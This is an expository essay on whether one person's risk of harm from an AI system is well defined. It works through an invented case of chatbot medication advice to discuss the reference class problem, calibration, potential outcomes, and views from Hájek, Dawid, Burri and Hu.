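# Is the harm an AI system does to one person well defined?

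## What a per-person probability of harm is meant to say

An individual risk is the probability that some event, such as an illness, an arrest or an injury, happens to one named person. Doctors, insurers and parole boards rely on such figures, and developers of AI systems make a similar claim when they call a system low-risk or safe for a particular user. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about what the figure refers to. The evidence for it comes from groups of people, but each person goes through the situation once. A claim of harm adds a second difficulty, because it compares what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

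In an invented case, 10,000 people follow a chatbot's advice about their medication, and 100 of them (1%) suffer a serious adverse event. The rate is 5% among the 400 users over 65 (20 people) and 0.4% among the 500 users who asked a pharmacist (2 people). Ana is one of only three users who are over 65 and asked a pharmacist. The record holds only totals, so nobody can look up what happened to her.

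We can ask a predictive question about Ana, how likely she is to have a bad outcome, and a causal one, how likely it is that the advice made her worse off. These are easy to confuse, but the first probability can be high even when the second is zero. Suppose 1,000 people share a grave diagnosis, and the same 900 of them will be in hospital within a year whether or not they consult a chatbot. As risk is usually calculated, each person has a 90% risk of being in hospital, but there is no chance that the chatbot put any of them there.

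### How likely is a bad outcome for Ana?

The obvious way to answer is to find people like Ana and count how many are harmed. Statisticians call the group they choose a reference class. If they choose people over 65, Ana's risk comes out at 5%. Real medical risk figures often come from counts like this. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) traces the number to its apparent source, a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie added that the risk differs for each woman. That may well be true, but a single figure for everyone with a mutation can't reflect those differences.

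Ana has three such figures: 1%, 5% and 0.4%. The first group contains the other two, so one might drop it as too coarse. That still leaves the over-65s and the pharmacist's customers, neither of which contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, define the reference class problem for an individual as belonging to two classes, neither inside the other, in which the outcome has different frequencies. Narrowing the class to the pharmacist's customers over 65 doesn't help. That class has three members, and at most two of them can have had the event, since only two of the pharmacist's customers did. The frequency is therefore 0%, 33% or 67%, none of which is a plausible estimate of Ana's risk.

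Calibration, the usual check on how well probabilities predict, cannot show which figure is right. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the people given a probability of *r*, a fraction *r* have the outcome. Someone who gives all 10,000 users a risk of 1% is calibrated, because 100 of them have the event. A forecaster who gives 5% to the over-65s and 0.83% to everyone else (80 events among 9,600 people) is also calibrated, as is one who gives 0.4% to those who asked a pharmacist and 1.03% to the rest (98 among 9,500). These three forecasters give Ana three different probabilities. Dawid points out that a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% and is always right is calibrated too.

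*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines calibration more broadly, as the requirement that the predictions for a set of events add up to the number that occur. On either definition, calibrated predictions give you, in Höltgen's words, "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". That is useful to someone who cares equally about every event in the set, as an insurer with identical policies might, but Ana cares about only one of them.

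### Did the advice make Ana worse off?

Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the system's action and one without it. For Ana, Y(1) is the outcome if she follows the advice and Y(0) is the outcome if she doesn't, where 1 means an adverse event and 0 means none. If she would have a bleed after following the advice but would otherwise be fine, then Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). In this example it is +1, so the advice harmed her. A value of −1 would mean that the advice spared her an event, and 0 would mean that it made no difference.

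None of this has a value until we specify what "without the advice" means. Holland (1986) stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Ana might otherwise have kept to her old dose, asked a different chatbot, or phoned her doctor. The advice could be harmful compared with phoning her doctor but harmless compared with asking the other chatbot.

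Once the alternative is fixed, the next obstacle is that Ana can't both follow the advice and not follow it. If she follows it, we observe Y(1) but never Y(0). Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Having Ana follow the advice one month and ignore it the next would show both outcomes only if she responded the same way each time and the first month had no lasting effect. Holland notes that assumptions of this sort are untestable. They are reasonable in practice for flicking a light switch on and off, but seem implausible for a woman over 65 changing her medication. Adding more users doesn't solve the problem, because we observe only one outcome for each of them too. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes the limitation as logical and not merely statistical.

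Unlike the effect on one person, the average treatment effect can be estimated. It is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across a population, which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), and those two means can come from different people. So researchers can give the chatbot to a random half of a group, withhold it from the other half, and subtract the second half's average outcome from the first's. If 1% have the event with the advice and 0.7% have it without, the average effect is an increase of 0.3 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for such trials, in which researchers randomly assign people access to an AI system and measure how access affects their behaviour, performance or wellbeing.

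The conditional average effect is the same mean difference among people who share specified characteristics. If the rates among users over 65 are 5% with the advice and 4% without, the effect for that group is one percentage point. People often mean this by an "individual" effect, and the field's terminology adds to the confusion. Vegetabile (2021) complains in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* that most "individual" effects in the literature are really conditional averages. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) still uses "individual treatment-response curve" for the expected outcome of a random individual with given characteristics.

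An invented case makes it easiest to see how much an average can hide, because we can list every potential outcome only in an invented case. Here are three ways that 20 of the 400 users over 65 could have an adverse event after following the advice.

| What lies behind the 20 events | Event either way | Event only with advice | Event only without advice | No event either way | Rate with advice | Rate without advice |
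|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness alone | 20 | 0 | 0 | 380 | 5% | 5% |
| Advice harms some, spares others | 0 | 20 | 20 | 360 | 5% | 5% |
| Advice alone | 0 | 20 | 0 | 380 | 5% | 0% |

The predictive answer for a member of this group is 5% in every row, but the number of people harmed is 0 in the top row and 20 in each of the others. A randomised trial would identify the bottom row, because nobody in that row has the event without the advice. It could not distinguish the top two rows, because both have the same event rates with and without the advice and an average effect of zero, even though the advice harmed nobody in the top row and caused every adverse event that occurred in the second.

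Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, use the example of a family of 20 Greek gods awaiting heart transplants. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, save six others, and make no difference to the remaining eight. A trial on this family could estimate the two death rates of 50%, but not how many the transplant would kill, save or leave unaffected, because that requires knowing how often each pair of outcomes, with and without a transplant, occurs in the same person.

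### Undefined, unknowable or imprecise

Someone who calls a figure for Ana meaningless may mean that it is imprecise, unknowable or undefined. If it is imprecise, the developer can collect more data. If it is unknowable, a claim about it may be true, but no study will ever confirm it. If it is undefined, a claim about it is neither true nor false until someone restates the claim.

A quantity is undefined when the words used for it don't pick out a single value. Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. Adding "as a woman over 65" to "Ana's risk" defines it in the same way, if the phrase means the frequency of harm in that group. The stronger claim is that no added words can define "Ana's own risk", because there is no further fact for them to describe.

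An unknowable quantity has a definite value that nobody can find out, like the number of birds in the air over Lisbon at noon on some day in 1500. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, call individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable". They argue that if every day had a 50% chance of rain, the weather records would look the same as if God had picked some days at random before the start of time, made rain certain on those days and ruled it out on the others. Likewise, each of the 400 older users might face a risk of 5%, or 20 of them might have been bound to have the event while the other 380 were never in danger, and the count of 20 fits both. Roth and colleagues also wonder whether finding the true values is a meaningful goal, given that the data don't determine them. This brings them closer to calling the values undefined, and the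 line between "unknowable" and "undefined" is itself disputed.

The most common complaint about such a probability is that it is imprecise. If 20 of 400 older users had the event, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate among such users runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. With 2,000 events among 40,000 users, it would narrow to between 4.8% and 5.2%. This imprecision differs from uncertainty about what will happen to one person. Dawid recounts an argument in which Hart, Michie and Cooke, writing in 2007 about scores that predict violence, confused the two. They imagined a player who draws a card and wins unless it is a diamond, and they gave the 75% chance of winning a single deal a margin of error from 12% to 99%. But with a full, well-shuffled deck the chance is exactly 75%, even though the player doesn't know which card will come.

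A real model's risk estimate for one person depends on modelling choices as well as sample size. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained tens of thousands of models to estimate the risk of ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in the random sample of patients used for training, the middle 95% of the estimates for each patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000, so more data largely removed this imprecision. When the team also varied the modelling method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span was still 0.39 with 10,000 training patients (synthetic ones, at that sample size). For one patient, the estimates covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Barreñada and colleagues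 also write that truly individual risks do not exist, but they base this on the reference class problem. The experiment can't establish it, because the estimates would scatter in the same way if every patient had a true risk and most of the models missed it.

Answers to the causal question can also be imprecise, unknowable or undefined. An average effect estimated from a trial is only imprecise. The effect of the advice on Ana is unknowable if there is a fact about what would have happened to her without it, and undefined if there isn't. The share of users whom the advice harmed is an intermediate case, because data can narrow it to a range but not to a single number, however many users join the trial.

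### Where the positions differ

On the predictive question, Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the frequency interpretation of probability and its main rivals alike, and Barreñada and colleagues deny that anyone has a truly individual risk. Dawid tentatively holds that Ana can have a usable risk, but only relative to an information base, the set of facts about her that the forecaster takes into account. Höltgen treats every probability, even a casino's, as the output of some method of prediction. Fuller thinks doctors should read a single patient's probability as a degree of belief, though Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the issue. Roth and colleagues hold that people who share the same data can always reach agreement on nearly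 everyone's probability, with no guarantee that it is true. On the causal question, Mueller and Pearl define harm by comparing a person's two potential outcomes and try to work out its probability. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call that approach "dangerously misguided" and would choose the action with the better expected outcome for people with the same known features. They also doubt that the outcome Ana didn't have is real, except in rare cases where someone could have predicted it perfectly. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, keep the potential outcomes but let them vary with time and chance, so the effect on even one person need not be a single fixed number.

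## The view that no person has one true risk

People who deny that anyone has one true risk usually argue from the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be correct. If John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, the first figure counts against moving there and the second counts in favour. Venn thought nobody could decide whether Smith should go without further data.

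The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem and, in 1949, proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Under this rule, we can discard the overall 1% for Ana, but we can't choose between the 5% for over-65s and the 0.4% for the pharmacist's customers. Reichenbach thought that in such cases we could draw no conclusion until we had more data on people who belong to both classes.

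### Why the narrowest class doesn't settle it

Suppose the developer checks the files of the three users who belong to both classes and finds no adverse events. A rate of 0 out of 3 is weak evidence about the next such user, because even with a long-run rate of 63%, all three would avoid an adverse event about one time in twenty. The rate isn't a risk for Ana, because she is one of the three and the developer now knows that she had no adverse event.

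More data on the overlap would help at first. But perhaps Ana also takes a blood thinner, lives alone and had a fall last winter, and each of these facts defines a narrower class. If we include only other people identical to her in every way, the class is empty, as Roth and Tolbert note of a similar case. If we count Ana herself, it has one member and a frequency of either 0% or 100%. Thorn points out in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that if this class of one took priority over larger ones, it would override every informative frequency we have.

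So we have to stop narrowing somewhere, and under Reichenbach's rule the stopping point depends on what counts as "reliable". A statistician who wants at least 450 people in a class would reject the 400 over-65s and give Ana a risk of 0.4%. Another who wants at least ten adverse events would reject the pharmacist's customers, who had only two, and give her 5%. Both standards are sensible. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed stopping at a class that no further division would split into parts with different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert object that this condition covers every possible division, so nobody could verify it with finite data.

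Thorn disagrees with Reichenbach and thinks we can often combine the two rates even when we know nothing useful about the overlap. We pair each of the 400 older users with each of the pharmacist's 500 customers, and keep only the pairs in which both people had the event or neither did. Ana paired with herself is one of these, since she can't have two different outcomes. Both people had the event in 20 × 2 = 40 pairs, and neither did in 380 × 498 = 189,240. The event therefore occurred in 40 of the 189,280 pairs, or about 0.02%, and Thorn thinks this is the probability we should give Ana. For rates r₁ and r₂, the formula is r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)). Thorn argues that the class of pairs is more specific than either class alone, so anyone who prefers specific classes should prefer this answer too.

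Thorn's formula gives a strange answer for Ana. Users over 65 have five times the average rate, yet taking her age into account lowers her probability from 0.4% to 0.02%. The formula treats a rate of 50% as neutral, so any lower rate counts as evidence against the event. A rival rule from the philosopher John Pollock also uses the overall rate. Ana's age multiplies the average by 5 and her visit to the pharmacist multiplies it by 0.4, which gives roughly 1% × 5 × 0.4 = 2%. Thorn objects that Pollock's rule makes us almost certain that the actual frequency among people who belong to both groups is close to the calculated one. In Ana's case it can't be, because only three people belong to both, and no group of three can have a rate of 2%. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would conclude only that her probability lies between 0.4% and 5%. Anyone who wants a formula must first choose among these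 approaches, and Pollock's puts Ana's risk about a hundred times higher than Thorn's.

### Whether another kind of probability escapes

All of this assumes that Ana's probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007) argues that giving up this assumption doesn't help, because each of the main interpretations of probability either has its own version of the problem or gives us too little to act on.

A frequentist has to name a class, because a frequency is always a frequency in some class. Some frequentists replace actual counts with the frequency in an imaginary endless series of similar cases, but someone still has to decide which cases are similar. Richard von Mises, one of the best-known frequentists, therefore held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person.

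The classical interpretation, which goes back to Laplace, counts equally possible cases instead of people. If the cases for Ana are an event and no event, her probability of an event is 1/2. If they are a bleed, a stroke and no event, it is 2/3. Her probability depends on how the possibilities are divided, just as it depended on how the users were grouped.

On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim. Evidence about Ana's age supports a different figure from evidence about her pharmacist. Rudolf Carnap advised using all the evidence we have. But he described a continuum of methods that give different probabilities for the same evidence, and the probability also depends on the language we use to describe that evidence.

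Propensity theorists think of probability as a physical tendency, like a glass's tendency to break. Some attach the tendency to a repeatable set-up, such as a woman over 65 following this advice. The probability then depends on how the set-up is described, just as it depended on the choice of class. Others attach the tendency to the complete state of the world at the moment Ana reads the advice, which would give her a single probability. But that moment will never recur, so nobody can measure the probability through repeated trials, and the theory doesn't explain why Ana should act on it.

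Subjectivists take a probability to be someone's degree of belief. The most liberal subjectivists require only that beliefs obey the rules of probability, so a doctor may be 90% sure that Ana will have an adverse event as long as the doctor is also 10% sure that she won't. Hájek calls this "spectacularly permissive". A stricter subjectivist can require beliefs to match known frequencies, but Ana belongs to several groups in which adverse events have different frequencies.

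Hájek calls the accounts that avoid the problem "no-theory theories", because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. This doesn't prove that Ana has no true risk. Hájek examines the existing interpretations, and a new one might do better. The complaint about a chance set by the complete state of the world is that we can't find it or say why it matters, but Ana could still have such a chance, such as a 3% chance of an event.

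Hájek thinks the metaphysical question of which number is Ana's probability disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. He concedes that she still faces the epistemological question of which number to use when she decides whether to follow the advice.

Höltgen doesn't think the lack of one true risk is a problem. Different methods of prediction are calibrated on different sets of events, so we can choose one that is calibrated on the sets we care about. Suppose having no umbrella on a wet day is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day. You should carry one whenever the forecast probability of rain is above 25%. If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast, then over the whole period you will do at least as well with this threshold as with any other, without needing to know the true chance of rain on any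 particular day.

That helps a developer with 10,000 users more than it helps Ana. Höltgen admits that we can't expect predictions to be calibrated over only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and suggests more caution in such cases.

### What a calibrated score means for one person

Writers on algorithmic fairness often present calibration as a reassurance to individuals. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group *d* on some list and for every score *r*, a fraction *r* of the people with that score have the outcome:

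P(outcome | score = *r*, group = *d*) = *r*

The philosopher Brian Hedden, among others, takes this to show that a score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this does not follow, because each person belongs to many groups and the list covers only some of them.

In Hu's example, an algorithm gives everyone in eight equally large groups a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome. These are the actual rates:

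| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. It isn't calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men have the outcome and only 67.5% of the women do. Emily is a white woman of 20. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we treat her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we treat her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. We can't tell which of these figures to believe just from knowing that the score is calibrated by race and age.

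We could add sex to the list, but Hu shows that no predictor can be calibrated in every group unless it is perfect. An imperfect predictor either gives a score below 100% to someone who has the outcome or gives a score above 0% to someone who doesn't. In the first case, the people who share that score and have the outcome form a group with an outcome rate of 100%, which is above their score, so the predictor is not calibrated in that group. In the second case, the people who share that score and don't have the outcome form a group with a rate of 0%, which is below their score. A perfect predictor has no such groups, because it scores everyone who has the outcome at 100% and everyone who doesn't at 0%. The forecaster who gave all 10,000 chatbot users a risk of 1% is not calibrated in the group of 100 users who had an adverse event.

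Any list that leaves out some groups therefore needs a defence. Hu argues that if we claim scores calibrated by race mean the same thing for everyone, we are claiming that race is the right reference class for each person. In that case, nothing else we learned about Emily, such as that she has a disability, should change our estimate of her risk. And if we knew the right class for each person, we could look up its rate directly and wouldn't need calibration to reassure us.

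A defender of calibration might make a weaker claim about groups, that women's scores mean the same on average as men's. Hu calls this "cold comfort" to the individuals concerned. But Hu objects only to reading calibration as a fact about what one person's score means, and leaves open that it could matter for fairness on other grounds.

The proof is correct, but it uses a group that nobody could pick out before the outcomes occurred. Suppose each of the 400 older users really has a 5% chance of an event, the same as the chance of rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die. A forecaster who gives each of them 5% is right about everyone's risk, but the forecast fails in the group of people who had the event. Roth and Tolbert would count only classes that we can identify with limited data and computing power. They also observe that true individual probabilities, if there are any, would be consistent with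 every reference class, and that a model could give these probabilities without revealing any outcome in advance. So a predictor can be imperfect in Hu's sense without being wrong about anyone's risk. Höltgen finds the same difficulty in decision-making. There are 2^*d* ways to make *d* yes-or-no decisions, and comparing them all would require perfect predictions, but in practice we need to compare only a few sensible policies.

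I think this reply shows that we shouldn't demand calibration in every group, but it doesn't answer most of Hu's argument. Emily's score also fails the more modest test, since sex is easy to record, and a developer could correct it. Multicalibration extends such corrections to a large collection of groups. But two models can pass every test we are able to run and still give Ana different numbers. Roth and Tolbert themselves say that statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for a single individual.

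### Risks to other people

When we drive a car or walk a dog, we impose a small risk on other people for a minor benefit. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that moral principles about such activities shouldn't refer to how much risk a particular person imposes. Many principles do refer to this. Utilitarians tell us to multiply each possible harm by its probability. Robert Nozick asks how low the probability of harm must be for imposing it not to violate someone's rights. James Lenman compares a country drive that exposes the locals to a one in a million risk of death with a hobby of setting off explosions in the kitchen, which exposes the neighbours to a one in ten risk. Burri remarks that Lenman simply stipulates these numbers.

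By "probability" she means the degree of belief that a conscientious reasoner who knows statistics would have on the available evidence. Her own example is the risk of an accident when you walk Faustus, your Pit Bull. Suppose you use national accident statistics to work out a rate of 0.00000137 accidents per hour of dog-walking, or about one every 730,000 hours. Faustus belongs to a breed with a dangerous reputation and you live in a crowded city, which both suggest a higher risk. But he is good-natured and almost always on a leash, and you have a lot of experience with dogs.

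You could look for studies on each of these factors, but that would take a lot of time and statistical skill, and you would have to do it for every risky thing you do, and again if you got a second dog. You could guess instead. Burri imagines you multiplying the national rate by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then dividing it by five for your experience, by two for the dog's temperament and by two for the leash. These adjustments cancel out, leaving you with the national rate. If the true factor for the breed were a thousand, the true risk would be a hundred times your estimate. Guessing also invites wishful thinking, since many owners are sure their own dog would never attack anyone. Or you could use the national rate unadjusted, but it describes the average walk, and you have good reason to think yours is different. Burri concludes that a principle based on individual risks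 can't guide you.

Some philosophers would be unmoved, because they want a principle to explain what makes an act right or wrong, even if no one can apply it. Burri has a separate argument for them. An ideal reasoner will often recognise relevant factors that the evidence doesn't allow anyone to quantify, and would then decline to give a number. On Burri's definition, this means there is no determinate probability, and so no fact about whether it is small enough. Walking Faustus would then be neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible. Burri accepts that morality may contain some indeterminacy, but finds it implausible that everyday activities like this one involve so much. If the ideal reasoner were instead imagined to run the missing studies, Burri thinks ordinary people would have to act on evidence they don't have.

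Burri distinguishes this problem from the reference class problem. She grants that there is a right class for your walk, defined by every factor that the ideal reasoner considers potentially relevant, but we have no data for that class. Answering Hájek on the reference class problem would therefore leave her objection unanswered.

Her alternative relies on the rules of due care that a society has worked out, such as leash requirements. Such a rule is defensible if society-wide data show that risks are low enough when people generally follow it, and that no other workable rule would keep them similarly low with less restriction. She thinks people should normally follow the rule, except where its purpose doesn't fit their circumstances. Stefanie, a retired police dog handler who adopts an elderly Labrador, may skip a compulsory basic training course because she already has the skills it teaches.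 Bill, a beginner, shouldn't take on an aggressive Pit Bull that could overpower him, even if he would always keep it on a leash.

Burri's case is weaker where a rough estimate of the risk is enough, and often it is. She concedes this for Lisa, an experienced handler who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. Everything about Lisa lowers the risk, so the national average is an upper limit for her, and if the average is acceptable then so is her walk. Burri thinks this reasoning fails for people like you, some of whose circumstances raise the risk while others lower it. But you could take the highest plausible value for each factor that raises the risk and ignore the factors that lower it. With factors of ten and two, the risk is at most about one in 36,500 per hour. If that is acceptable, the walk is permissible, whatever the exact figure. Lenman's comparison doesn't need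 exact figures either, because even if the drive were a thousand times more dangerous than he supposes, it would still be a hundred times safer for others than the explosions.

The method fails if we can't put a sensible limit on one of the factors. With a factor of a thousand for the breed, the upper limit rises to one in 365 per hour, or about one accident a year for someone who walks an hour a day. So upper limits reduce the range of indeterminate cases but don't eliminate them.

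Burri's alternative also needs risk comparisons. Lawmakers choose a reference class when they decide whether to write one rule for all dogs or a stricter one for Pit Bulls. The exceptions for Stefanie and Bill depend on judging that one of them is less risky than the rule assumes and the other more risky. Burri's alternative does remove the number attached to each person. That seems right to me where data are poor, and it fits Höltgen's suggestion that we should justify policies rather than single acts.

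Some of Ana's circumstances suggest a higher risk and others a lower one, as yours do with Faustus. The totals can't confirm that her risk is at most 5%, even if asking a pharmacist can only help. Older people might ask a pharmacist because they have complicated prescriptions, and then Ana could be at higher risk than most users over 65.

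## The view that a person's risk is real but relative to information

Hájek proposes that probability is fundamentally a relation between an event and a condition. On his view, Ana has no single probability of an adverse event. She has a 5% probability given that she is over 65 and a 0.4% probability given that she asked a pharmacist. These statements can both be true, because the two figures would contradict each other only if they were estimates of a single probability.

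Textbooks usually treat conditional probabilities as derivative. They define the probability of an event given that someone is over 65 as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities:

P(event | over 65) = P(event and over 65) / P(over 65)

In the chatbot's records this is 0.2% divided by 4%, or 5%. Hájek reverses the order and takes conditional probability as basic. "Ana's probability" is then incomplete without the information it is conditional on, just as "the distance to Lisbon" is incomplete without a starting point. Lisbon is about 500 km from Madrid and 270 km from Porto, and both distances are correct.

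Ana meets both conditions at once, so she cannot ignore either figure the way a traveller in Madrid can ignore the distance from Porto. The proposal therefore does not settle which figure she should use, as Hájek concedes.

Even specifying a condition may not determine a single probability. Hájek suggested that frequentists could at least give the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Höltgen replies that different mortality tables would give different probabilities for the same description. Likewise, the rate is 5% among this chatbot's users over 65, but it could be different among next year's users over 65.

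### From a group's frequency to one person's risk

Dawid gives the most detailed account of how a risk can belong to one person and still depend on information. He starts by distinguishing "groupist" theories, which attach probabilities to groups, from "individualist" theories, which attach them to single events. For a groupist, 5% is a fact about 400 people. In personal probability, the main individualist theory, Ana's risk is the odds at which a particular person with particular information would bet on her having an event. Groupists must explain what the 400 people have to do with Ana, and individualists why anyone's bets should match the frequencies.

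A frequentist can apply a group's frequency to one member if the members are identical in all relevant characteristics. That is plausible for tosses of the same coin but not for 400 patients.

A personalist needs only a weaker assumption, exchangeability. Outcomes are exchangeable for you if your probability for any pattern of them depends only on how many events it contains, not on their order. With three users, for example, you would have to think that an event for the first user alone is as probable as an event for the third user alone. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that if you take this view of an endless series, you must be certain that the frequency of the event will settle down to some value. He also proved that if you learned that value, you should adopt it as your probability for each member of the series.

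People can differ and still be exchangeable for you. If you know that a class contains both brilliant and weak students but can't tell which are which, you can treat their exam results as exchangeable. The failure rate is then your probability that one of them, Karl, will fail. If you learn that Karl is particularly bright, the rate still predicts how many students will fail, but you can no longer use it for Karl. Similarly, a developer who knows only that Ana is over 65 can put her risk at 5%, but one who also knows about the pharmacist can't do so without some reason to think that the visit makes no difference.

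Dawid uses Karl to show that one person can have more than one defensible risk estimate. Suppose the students take many exams, and you don't know which exams are harder. To estimate the risk that Karl fails Statistics, you could use his failure rate in his other exams or the other students' failure rate in Statistics. Exchangeability justifies both estimates. They will usually differ, because the first ignores how hard Statistics is and the second ignores Karl's ability.

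Even if Karl could retake Statistics endlessly, his failure rate over all those attempts need not reveal a risk that he had at the start. Suppose each failure lowers his confidence and each pass restores it. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one ball for "pass" and one for "fail". After each draw, you return the ball and add another of the same kind. Karl's chance of failing the first attempt is 1/2, and if he fails, his chance of failing the second is 2/3. The attempts are exchangeable, which means that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. For example, a fail followed by a pass has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a pass followed by a fail. His failure rate will therefore settle, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending largely on luck in the early attempts.

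### From individual forecasts to group frequencies

Dawid then tries the opposite approach, starting with a forecaster who gives every individual a probability, by whatever method, and asking how these forecasts must relate to what happens. The forecaster doesn't have to assume that the individuals are alike, or exchangeable, and nobody has to know any true probabilities.

Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. It rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, so the forecaster passes the usual calibration test. But the forecasts fail on a subset of days that we can choose without looking at the weather. If we take only the odd-numbered days, the average forecast is still 50%, but it rains on all of them or none.

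In the most demanding test, we can choose the days using anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. We can't use the outcomes, because that would require calibration among only the people who turn out to have an event, which is impossible. Roth and Tolbert consider multicalibration closely related to this idea.

Forecasters can't dismiss these tests as unfair. Dawid showed in 1982 that forecasters whose forecasts follow from a consistent set of probabilities must be certain of passing each test in the long run, so if they fail one, something has happened that they were sure wouldn't happen.

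If two forecasters use the same information base and both pass the most demanding test, their forecasts must converge. Suppose the first gave a probability at least five percentage points higher than the second on infinitely many days. We could select exactly those days, because both forecasts depend only on information available at the time. Each forecaster's average probability would have to match the frequency of rain on those days, which is impossible if the averages are at least five points apart. So gaps that large can occur on only finitely many days, and the same argument works for any smaller gap. In this sense, Dawid finds individual risks to be essentially unique, relative to an information base.

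The result is easy to apply when the forecaster's information is simple. One instrument for predicting violence sorts offenders into nine categories. A forecaster who knows only the category must give everyone in it the same probability, and passes only if that probability is the category's actual reoffending rate. If a forecaster knows only whether each chatbot user is over 65, and the rates in the record stay the same, Ana's risk is 5%.

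With richer information, the result no longer determines a value for any one person. Suppose the forecaster has a full medical file on every user and no two files are alike. Raising Ana's probability from 5% to 90% would leave every long-run average unchanged, because one person makes no difference to an average over an endless series. Even in a group of 400, it would raise the average forecast only from 5% to 5.2%. We could try to detect the change by testing smaller groups, but if a group contained only Ana, her forecast would again have to be 0% or 100%. Höltgen complains that Dawid leaves it unclear which finite groups matter.

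The correct forecasts are also typically impossible to compute. No fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. For any such rule, there is a possible sequence in which it rains on every day the rule gives a probability below 50% and on no others. A forecaster who randomises can guarantee the usual kind of calibration with high probability, but Höltgen notes that such methods often converge to the average rate.

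Dawid also admits that it is unclear how to arrange many students who retake many exams into the single sequence that the tests use. Different arrangements could impose inconsistent requirements on the forecasts.

### Why two correct forecasters can disagree about Ana

The uniqueness result applies only to forecasters who have the same information. Suppose that Ana takes a blood thinner. One forecaster knows only the ages of the 400 users over 65, while a second also knows which of them take a blood thinner.

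| Users over 65 | Number | Events | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a blood thinner | 100 | 14 | 5% | 14% |
| Don't take one | 300 | 6 | 5% | 2% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. The first gives 400 people a risk of 5%, and 20 of them have an event. The second gives 100 of those people a risk of 14%, and 14 have an event. It gives the other 300 a risk of 2%, and 6 have an event. Ana's risk is 5% relative to her age and 14% relative to her age and medication. The second forecaster's figures also average 5% across the whole group, as Dawid shows they must in the long run if both forecasters use what they know correctly.

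Proper scoring gives us a reason to prefer the second forecaster, which calibration alone does not. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score, which is strictly proper, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over the 400 users, the first forecaster's penalties total 19.00 and the second's total 17.92.

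Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove that this advantage is general. If two forecasters use their information correctly and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster has a lower expected penalty under any strictly proper rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives a similar result for forecasters who start from the same prior probabilities.

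The theorem doesn't cover Ana's original dilemma, because a forecaster who knows users' ages and one who knows about their visits to the pharmacist each lack information the other has. We can still compare their penalties over all 10,000 users, which total 98.33 for the forecaster who uses age and 98.98 for the one who uses pharmacist visits. Age is slightly more useful for predicting events in this population, but we learn almost nothing from this about the three people who are over 65 and asked a pharmacist.

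Waiting to see what happens to Ana doesn't settle the matter either. If she has no event, the forecast of 5% has a penalty of 0.0025 and the forecast of 14% has a penalty of 0.0196. The less informed forecaster therefore does better on her, and on 86 of the 100 users who take a blood thinner. The better informed forecaster has the lower total penalty, by doing much better on the 14 who have an event and slightly better on most of the people who don't take the drug.

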